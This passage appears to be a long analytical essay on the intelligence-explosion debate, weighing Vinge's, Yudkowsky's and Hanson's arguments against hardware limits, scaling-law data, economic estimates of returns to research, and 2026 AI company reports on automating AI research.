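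A lower ceiling on current chip technology could matter more. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the technology's efficiency can improve only 200-fold. At one doubling every two years, that would take about 15 years, and further progress would then depend on a successor. Builders could still add more chips. Forethought roughly estimates that AI could use 300,000 times as much power as it did in 2025 without anyone collecting energy in space.

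Physical limits on technology restrict what can happen after superhuman intelligence arrives. They rule out infinite progress, including the two methods Yudkowsky said he knew for building infinitely fast chips with 1997 technology, so an intelligence explosion must eventually end. But Forethought estimates that better software, better chips and greater production could together multiply effective computing power by about 10²³ using energy collected on Earth, and by about 10³² using all the sun's energy. An explosion that stopped at either level would be consistent with both Sandberg's and Vinge's views.

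Yudkowsky was therefore right that the physical limits are high enough, but wrong about how easy that would make it to create a superhuman mind. He proposed running random programs until one of them was a "Power", his word for such a mind. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible programs of 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Spending a single operation on each would take more operations than the universe has performed so far. A quantum computer can search in roughly the square root of the number of steps, but that would only double the length to 100 bytes. No one expects a superhuman mind to fit into 100 bytes, so someone would still have to work out how to write the program.

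## Software complexity as a barrier to superhuman machines

Vinge thought that people might never work out how to write the software for superhuman machines. In September 1998, he ranked a future without a singularity second among the possible outcomes, because programmers might fail to manage complexity. Such a failure could delay these machines indefinitely, even if chips kept improving.

### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's law

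In his replies to the symposium, Vinge named the barrier "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the effectiveness of the best possible software is proportional to the logarithm of hardware power, which includes speed, bandwidth and memory. He was imagining what analysts might say in 2050 if the singularity had never come, and didn't claim that the rule was true. He called his wording a bungle because he hadn't said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

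The rule is E = a log₂(H/H₁), where E is effectiveness, H is hardware power, H₁ is the power at which software achieves nothing, and a is a constant. If hardware power doubles every two years, E rises by a every two years. Over twenty years, hardware power grows by a factor of 1,024, but effectiveness rises by only 10a. Doubling effectiveness from 10a to 20a takes twenty years, and doubling it again takes another forty.

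Progress is then a straight line rather than an S-curve. It has no ceiling and no runaway, and it crosses any fixed threshold if it continues long enough. But because of the logarithm, the huge hardware gains that physics allows yield far fewer steps of progress. By Forethought's estimates, chips could become about three million times as efficient, and AI could use 300,000 times as much power without energy from space. Together these allow nearly a trillion times as much computing, but that is only about 40 doublings, each of which adds one step. Anyone who believes the Counterpoint therefore can't dismiss hardware limits as easily as Yudkowsky did.

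The straight line also depends on hardware doubling at a steady pace. If better software sped up chip design so that the percentage growth rate of hardware was proportional to E, then dE/dt would also be proportional to E, and effectiveness would grow exponentially despite the logarithm.

Alexander Chislenko had a similar worry. He asked the symposium to suppose that people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and that in 40 years they would have a million times as much memory and speed, or about one doubling every two years. They would then get only "a lot of very fast insects", he wrote. He argued that anything better would need better design methods, which would have to come from either slow humans or automated evolution. He saw great promise in evolving programs, but expected this method to work poorly where each trial takes a long time, as with spaceship controls,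 or where mistakes kill people, as with nuclear power plants.

Hanson rejected the idea that limits on the complexity people can handle would stop progress. He argued that individuals have such limits but humanity as a whole does not, and that groups already manage systems no single person understands. In the open discussion collected by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan gave the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel as examples.

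This is a good objection to a hard ceiling, but a weaker one to the Counterpoint, which accepts that larger systems are possible and claims only that they are expensive. Ten programmers form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950. Vinge expected large systems to be "nibbled to death by rats" through many small failures of coordination. His first example was the Y2K problem, the fear that programs storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. Repairs were expensive, but the date passed with few serious failures, which fits Hanson's view better than Vinge's.

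### The Age of Failed Dreams

By itself, the Counterpoint implies only slow progress. To predict a halt, Vinge needed software failures to affect hardware, and two of his later talks describe how they might. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware growth levels off and programmers spend their time searching through old code or reinventing it. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) goes through the steps by which software failures could affect hardware.

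Companies try to use their growing hardware for ever more ambitious systems, and some projects fail too badly for any amount of money to hide. Full automation fails especially badly, since human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug could send a dozen to the same point at once. Customers then lose interest in faster machines that nobody can properly use, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails, though no physical barrier is near. Materials research stagnates too, partly because it no longer gets new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving. People end up with excellent entertainment and enormous databases, but without strong AI.

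This feedback turns the straight line into an S-curve. Hardware progress levels off far below what physics allows because nobody will pay for further improvement.

Vinge called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He had already used a similar phrase in his novels, where people in the Slow Zone look back on our own time as the "era of failed dreams". His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. The people of most lasting importance in it are archaeologists and those who search old software for something useful.

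In 2007, Vinge described three possible futures if humanity survived a century without a singularity. One was a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, which could end civilisation in an afternoon. Another was a version of the golden age described by Gunther Stent, who had argued that prosperity would weaken the ambition behind progress. In Vinge's version, population declines peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and people have thousands of years to catch up on insights they missed in the rush of the present. He thought a third future much more plausible, a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. His main recommendation was to build self-sufficient settlements in space, after making launches at least ten times cheaper. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

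So far customers have stayed interested in faster hardware. They have paid steadily rising prices for Nvidia's data-centre chips, largely to run AI, the kind of software Vinge feared would never be developed.

### Vinge's test and its result

Vinge had also proposed a way to tell in advance which future was coming. He suggested watching how people built their largest systems rather than relying on painful system failures as a sign, since some would happen on the way to a singularity too. If people continued with deterministic software engineering, in which programmers plan what each part will do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If very powerful hardware brought non-deterministic, biological methods into use, he thought a singularity was likely. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years (by 2008 or 2013). He warned that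 this was even more speculative than usual.

By 2005 he reserved mathematical proof for very constrained programs and ordinary engineering for projects with a reasonably clear specification. That left what he called "Mongo Projects", very large systems that customers badly want but can describe only vaguely. For these he looked to biological models such as neural networks, and thought the hardware might at last be good enough to run them. Programming would come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching. The resulting software would waste far more computing power than the worst programmers' code did in 2005, and nobody would be able to see exactly where the waste was.

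That is a fair description of modern AI. A neural network is a large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the network performs well, without anyone specifying how it should work inside. In 2012 such a network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, within Vinge's ten to fifteen years. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published fourteen years later, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes current AI development as mostly harnessing the results of one simple training process that people find hard to interpret, and calls the product "an alien mind".

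The test therefore gave a clear result in favour of the singularity, but its implications are less clear. Learning avoids the problem that worried Vinge in 1998, because programmers no longer have to understand every part of a system to build it. But a biological method's results are not guaranteed to improve faster than the logarithm of the hardware, and evolution itself needed billions of years. Researchers would have to measure whether learned systems escape the Counterpoint.

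### Scaling laws and OpenAI's record

The measurements begin with pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which is equivalent to choosing at random among 2.7 tokens each time.

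In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in computing power, amount of data and number of parameters. The exponent for computing was about −0.05, so doubling the computing lowers the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11%. If effectiveness means the fall in loss, this is slightly worse than Murphy's Counterpoint. The gains shrink instead of staying equal, because each doubling removes a fixed percentage of the remaining loss.

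In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, hoping that AI companies would agree on limits tied to loss. It had measured them on its own code, which it had kept out of the models' training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, models became very capable at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. OpenAI expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, just as it hadn't known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels.

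In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This is the opposite of what the 2020 power law would suggest, which is that the loss falls more and more slowly if computing grows by a steady percentage.

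The change may be smaller than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

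A rough calculation supports gw. The loss fell by about 16% between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 in 2026. With the 2020 exponent, that takes about 37 times as much computing, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms, which is a little less than a threefold increase every year. That average is not extraordinary. The exponent comes from other text and the calculation ignores any lower limit on the loss, so it can't rule out a real acceleration in 2026, but it shows that catching up could explain much of one.

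Part of the flat stretch might also come from the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's change in how text is divided into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a better model could show the same loss per token. That could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't produce the steep fall of 2026 unless the tokens changed again. Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text for the test. Comparing companies is harder still because they use different data, an objection that Microsoft's head of AI made, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

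### Why loss and ability can follow different curves

Pretraining is only part of what makes a model useful. Replying to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which rates models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

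| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's loss stagnated for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while its models learned to reason.

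But reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, its charts showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing used, both in training and in answering. This matches Murphy's Counterpoint almost exactly, at least until accuracy approaches 100%.

Progress that looks logarithmic on one measure can be exponential on another. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, that length doubles to 138 steps. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, task length keeps doubling, as METR's time horizons have.

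Nobody can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and OpenAI does not know how low that floor is for its data. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. If so, the loss curve will level off like the end of an S-curve while ability continues to rise.

Whether the Counterpoint is true depends on what "effectiveness" means, which Vinge did not define. The Counterpoint fits learned systems fairly well if effectiveness means accuracy on a fixed exam, but it has failed badly if effectiveness means the length of task that a system can complete. Long tasks are surely closer to what superhuman research would require.

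Hardware has also explained less of the progress than the Counterpoint suggests. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are about 2 × 10²⁵, less than two and a half doublings below that, yet the newer models are much more capable. A defender of the Counterpoint can correctly reply that its rule limits the best *possible* software and that GPT-4 was far from the best. But then nobody can use the rule to predict a barrier without knowing how far today's software is from the limit.

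Some abilities seem to improve more slowly. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. Models taking the benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Naam found AI much weaker at the messy research inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends imply. That research resembles Vinge's Mongo Projects, in which customers can't say exactly what they want. Vinge thought biological methods were most necessary for these projects, which are hard to turn into reinforcement learning tasks because no program can reliably score the result.

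Vinge had also expected biological methods to be more reliable for very large systems, even where lives depended on them, and noted that people had trusted their lives to animals before. But small failure rates add up over a long task. A system that gets 98% of its steps right, and can't notice or repair its mistakes, completes a hundred-step task correctly only 13% of the time. Models that solve famous mathematical problems can check a proof and try again, which a system controlling aircraft often can't do.

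## Machines that speed up research against problems that get harder

In November 1996 Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that computers would become infinitely powerful four years after they could do the work of computer researchers. I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion without giving figures, and Yudkowsky supplied them. Hanson objected that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Economists have since measured how much harder it gets, and AI companies have begun to publish data on machines that do part of the research.

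### Four years to infinity

In his reply, Hanson quoted an argument based on the premise that computer power doubles every two years because human researchers need two years to double it. If the researchers are instead programs running on the newest computers, they still need two subjective years for each doubling, but after the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes only one calendar year. The next takes six months and the one after that three months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, or only 2.9 years if the programs moved to faster machines continuously instead of after each doubling.

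Eugene Leitl, another member, rejected the first step. He thought computers were already in "the saturation zone", because memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected parallel computing to bring one more jump. Once chipmakers could not print finer circuits, he thought, further progress would have to wait for nanotechnology. Parallel computing did bring a jump, but it was far larger than one would expect from a technology near saturation.

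Yudkowsky repeated the argument in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which projected that computers would match people around 2035. He called this projection pessimistic because it assumed the researchers would get faster but no cleverer. In September 1998 Hanson told the list that the essay came closer than anything else he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then criticised it.

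Yudkowsky answered within hours that he had meant the doublings as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He acknowledged that nothing justified assuming that they would continue forever, or that machines would have exactly the same abilities as people. But he still expected the singularity between an hour and a year after the first machine with superhuman scientific abilities. Once technology can improve intelligence, he argued, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. That is true of exponential growth and many curves that slow down, as well as of hyperbolic growth, so he needed a further reason to expect hyperbolic growth.

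### Hanson's objections

Hanson first replied in 1996 that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that a doubling would always take two subjective years. Another member answered the first objection by saying that the argument starts with machines about as intelligent as people and requires only more speed after that. The second objection is harder to answer, and Hanson developed it over the next two years.

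At the 1998 symposium, Hanson said he thought people were picturing an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter, a task that stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes. He expected the engineer to make the easiest improvements first, after which the task would get harder. Similarly, schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the value of further schooling eventually falls, and factory workers become more productive with practice, but more and more slowly.

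He gave two examples from society as a whole. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder. The IQ example is weak because higher scores probably did little to help people raise scores further, so there was hardly any feedback to observe. The engineers are a better example because they were using computers to improve computers.

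Hanson's third objection, in the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserved, was that the doubling time had never followed the amount of thought available. If all human thought counts, the doubling time should have shortened as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change. For most of history, people had no computers to improve. If only the thought of hardware researchers counts, the doubling time should have shortened as companies hired more of them. Hanson believed that it had not, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

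### Engineers who already used computers

Damien Sullivan pointed out that computers were already helping engineers design faster computers. Engineers used programs to lay out chips and simulate them before building them. He doubted that anyone could build the chips of 1998 without their predecessors, at least within two years. In his rough model of thinking, a person comes up with possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. People had already handed much of the remembering to paper and much of the evaluating to computers, which left them more time for ideas. The obvious next step was for machines to come up with the ideas, but he saw no reason why the resulting growth should be explosive instead of exponential.

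Yudkowsky took up this point ten years later in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He thought engineers who use computers get only weak feedback from them, like someone who buys one bond and spends the interest. To test this, he asked how much the pace of research would change if the computers changed. If Intel's engineers had to use machines ten years out of date, he guessed, the next doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. With machines from ten years in the future, it might take seventeen. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, six extra doublings would make them work 64 times as fast.

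He then wrote the 1996 argument as an equation. Let y be the elapsed subjective time. Computer speed grows exponentially in subjective time, so it is e^y in suitable units. Subjective time passes at the speed of the computers, which gives dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, so computer speed is 1/(C − t) and becomes infinite at date C. He again said this was not a realistic vision of the future. It left out improvements in the quality of thought, which he considered the interesting part.

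The equation also implies that a gap between one technology's S-curve and the next could delay machine researchers much less than human ones. Yudkowsky imagined that chips stop improving for ten years until someone finds a breakthrough. Researchers who run a thousand times faster than people could do those ten years of work in less than four days, provided that the breakthrough requires only thinking. If they have to build and test things in the physical world, the delay could be much longer.

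Hanson replied that growth need not accelerate just because several things help each other to grow, and that Yudkowsky's model lacked the usual parts of even the simplest economic growth models. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team to make better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools had made his team only a little faster.

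### How much harder each step can get

The disagreement becomes exact if each doubling of computer speed needs f times as much work as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes f/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 2(f/2) + 2(f/2)² + … = 2/(1 − f/2) years

as long as f is below 2. Yudkowsky's argument has f = 1, which means that research never gets harder.

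| f | Second doubling (years) | Third doubling (years) | Ten doublings (years) | Twenty doublings (years) | Infinitely many (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.13 | 67 | 686 | never |

If every doubling needs 50% more work than the last (f = 1.5), computer speed in the model still becomes infinite, but in eight years instead of four. At f = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and growth is exponential, with a doubling every two years. Sullivan expected this outcome. At f = 2.5, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and after t years computers are (1 + t/8)^3.1 times as fast as at the start. Progress never stops, but twenty doublings take almost seven centuries.

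Hanson was therefore right that research gets harder, but this prevents a runaway only if each doubling needs at least twice as much work as the last (f ≥ 2). The factor f can also change. Near a physical ceiling, further improvement becomes extremely hard, so f must eventually rise above 2. An S-curve with an explosive middle, like the mixed curve, has f below 2 at first and above 2 later.

Hanson had asked for figures, and the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published them in 2020 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Hanson was right that adding researchers had not shortened the doubling time. But chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more work than the last (1.15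 to the 21st power is roughly 18). With f = 1.15, Yudkowsky's researchers would reach infinity in 4.7 years instead of 4.

So the evidence Hanson expected to count against the argument supports most of it, at least for chips. The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work in a year. If they partly duplicate one another's work, useful work grew less than 18-fold and f is even lower. The larger problem is that research spending also pays for laboratories and equipment, which do not speed up when researchers think faster.

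Returns to research look much worse across the whole economy. Bloom and his co-authors found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If income grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so each doubling needs about six and a half times as much research as the last. Feedback from faster research would then fade quickly. An economist who looks at the whole economy and a programmer who looks at chips can therefore reach opposite conclusions from good data.

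### Returns to research on AI software

Recent work asks whether AI could set off an explosion by improving its own software, on roughly the computers that already exist. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. λ measures how strongly more effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more or better researchers, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β.

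Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r. When progress is steady, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time the research effort doubles. For chips it is about 5, because density doubled 21 times while effort doubled a little over four times. Growth runs away if r is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and fades if r is below 1. The work per doubling grows by a factor f = 2^(1 + β − λ) with each doubling, or 2^(1/r) if λ = 1. In that case, an f of 1.5 corresponds to an r of about 1.7, and an f of 2.5 to about 0.76. For any λ, the threshold r = 1 is the same as f = 2.

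Google DeepMind judged the early evidence inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, then the most detailed on software research, which found that returns might be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Eth and Davidson were more confident in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They compared research effort with improvements in AI algorithms and concluded that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. They also thought researchers could find ways around two obstacles, months-long training runs and expensive experiments.

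Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. For three areas of AI research, their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the third is entirely above the threshold.

Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to an f of 1.53. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Two months later, the formula gives an infinite rate of progress. They recognise that this is impossible, since some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited.

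The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. One would expect progress to be less than twice as fast, since researchers get in each other's way. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers and caused some of the progress. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make their estimate of r too high. They also list reasons why the estimate might be too low. For example, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and one brilliant researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones.

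The timing is sensitive to λ even if r is right. If the ratio stayed at about 1.39 but λ were 1, progress would become ten times as fast after 23 months instead of 17. If λ were 0.5, it would take 44 months. Runaway growth would still occur in both cases, but institutions would have more time to react.

The strongest reason to doubt the calculation is that experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, report an analysis in which better algorithms don't allow more experiments. Suppose a useful experiment must be a hundredth the size of the largest training run. An algorithm that makes each calculation twice as effective makes the largest run twice as powerful. The experiment then has to be twice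 as powerful too, so it takes as much computer time as before.

On the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest. This uncertainty matters more than the exact value of r, because all the estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing fast.

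Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined r with three other quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the losses when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. They guessed that the explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The paper uses much of the same 2024 data as Eth and Davidson's, so the two are not independent evidence. Surveyed AI researchers were more doubtful, with a median estimate of a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching people.

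### How much AI speeds up its own development

AI companies can now observe part of the feedback directly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

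Claude improved especially fast on tasks where someone else had set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

By Anthropic's measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of work that AI led with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the real gain could be larger.

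But speeding up researchers speeds up progress by less, because progress also depends on computing power. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had put the overall effect on its research and development "well short of" a doubling. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, which could happen within about a year. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research put the figure at about 5 and understood a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about 8. Anthropic's statement implied about 40, which Redwood Research found far too high.

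If progress rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed, each guess implies an exponent and a prediction of how much progress researchers would make if they worked four times as fast.

| Source of the guess | Research speed that doubles progress | Exponent | Progress at 4 times the research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
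| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

The exponent corresponds to λ, and all four values are far below 1.40. Some of the gap arises because overall progress includes growth in computing power, which faster researchers do not change. But even the exponents for software alone are only 0.3 to 0.9, assuming that software accounts for half of progress and so must improve three times as fast to double the total. People who watch the work closely therefore seem to expect much less from extra research effort than the historical estimates imply. This favours the slower versions of the explosion, but it does not settle whether r is above 1, since β might be lower too.

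The companies' measurements of the result also differ. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 15.5 points a year until Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, 1.86 times as fast. If the change in trend is dated to Opus 4.6 instead, the new pace is 4.28 times the old one, but that figure depends heavily on the two months between Opus 4.6 and its successor.

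OpenAI found much less acceleration. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate. The versions may not be comparable, and neither result shows that AI caused the change.

OpenAI's figure may also have come too early to reflect the effect of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff before June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human working day. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not increase as much as such figures, because computing power and the tasks hardest to automate would limit it.

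A second report under the same title followed in November. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers handed over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all of its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, to degrees that vary by task.

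People and AI still divide research work much as in Sullivan's 1998 model. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, while AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Infobae also reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

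Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 occasions when a researcher had chosen a poor next step. A second AI system, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the researcher's step with the one Claude proposed. It preferred Claude's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. The comparison is unfair to people because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly, but the later model's higher score is evidence that AI systems can get better at this kind of judgement.

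Anthropic accepts that the trends it describes may be S-curves, perhaps because more computing power and data cannot produce good research judgement. It considers this unlikely, and argues that most progress comes from routine cycles of trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people still had to choose the direction of research, and that made up 5% of today's work, machines could make research at most 20 times as fast, however good they became at everything else. This limit would stop Yudkowsky's doublings far short of infinity, but would still allow a large speedup.

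## Slow experiments, institutions and investment

No matter how fast machines do research, the results change the world only after people test them, pay for them and put them to use. At the 1998 symposium, Max More and Gregory Benford argued that these slower steps would determine how fast the world changed. Hanson had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier with a model of economic growth. None of the three based his argument on technology levelling off, so their objection differs from the S-curve argument, although people often make the two together.

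### More's surge and Benford's resistance

More attacked two assumptions he found in Vinge's account. One was that superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. The other was that everything then changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

He had no doubt that human-level AI would come. But he pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists haven't managed to raise it. A machine might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up the thinking. The machine would also still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

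This is the weaker part of his case. Dividing up the work doesn't help when each step depends on the one before, so a fast mind has an advantage there that no community can match. AI research is also a poor example of slow experiments, because most AI experiments run on computers. They can take months, but they don't require anyone to build a factory or recruit patients.

More's doubts about the second assumption are harder to dismiss. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics had arrived first. A single superintelligence, or even a few, would hardly speed up the whole economy. More therefore expected a "surge", in which progress accelerates beyond anything people are used to but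 never becomes nearly vertical.

More's main evidence, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), was that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, when companies finally reorganised their work around them. His best guess for the surge was around the middle of the 21st century. Kurzweil replied that world wars and the Great Depression had not slowed the underlying trends. That answers the fear that society might stop progress but not More's point about delay, because computers had been getting faster all through the decades when they made little difference to productivity.

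Vinge stood by his argument from faster simulation, but added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. Simulation saves time only where people already know enough to simulate accurately, so it could replace some of the experiments More described, but not all.

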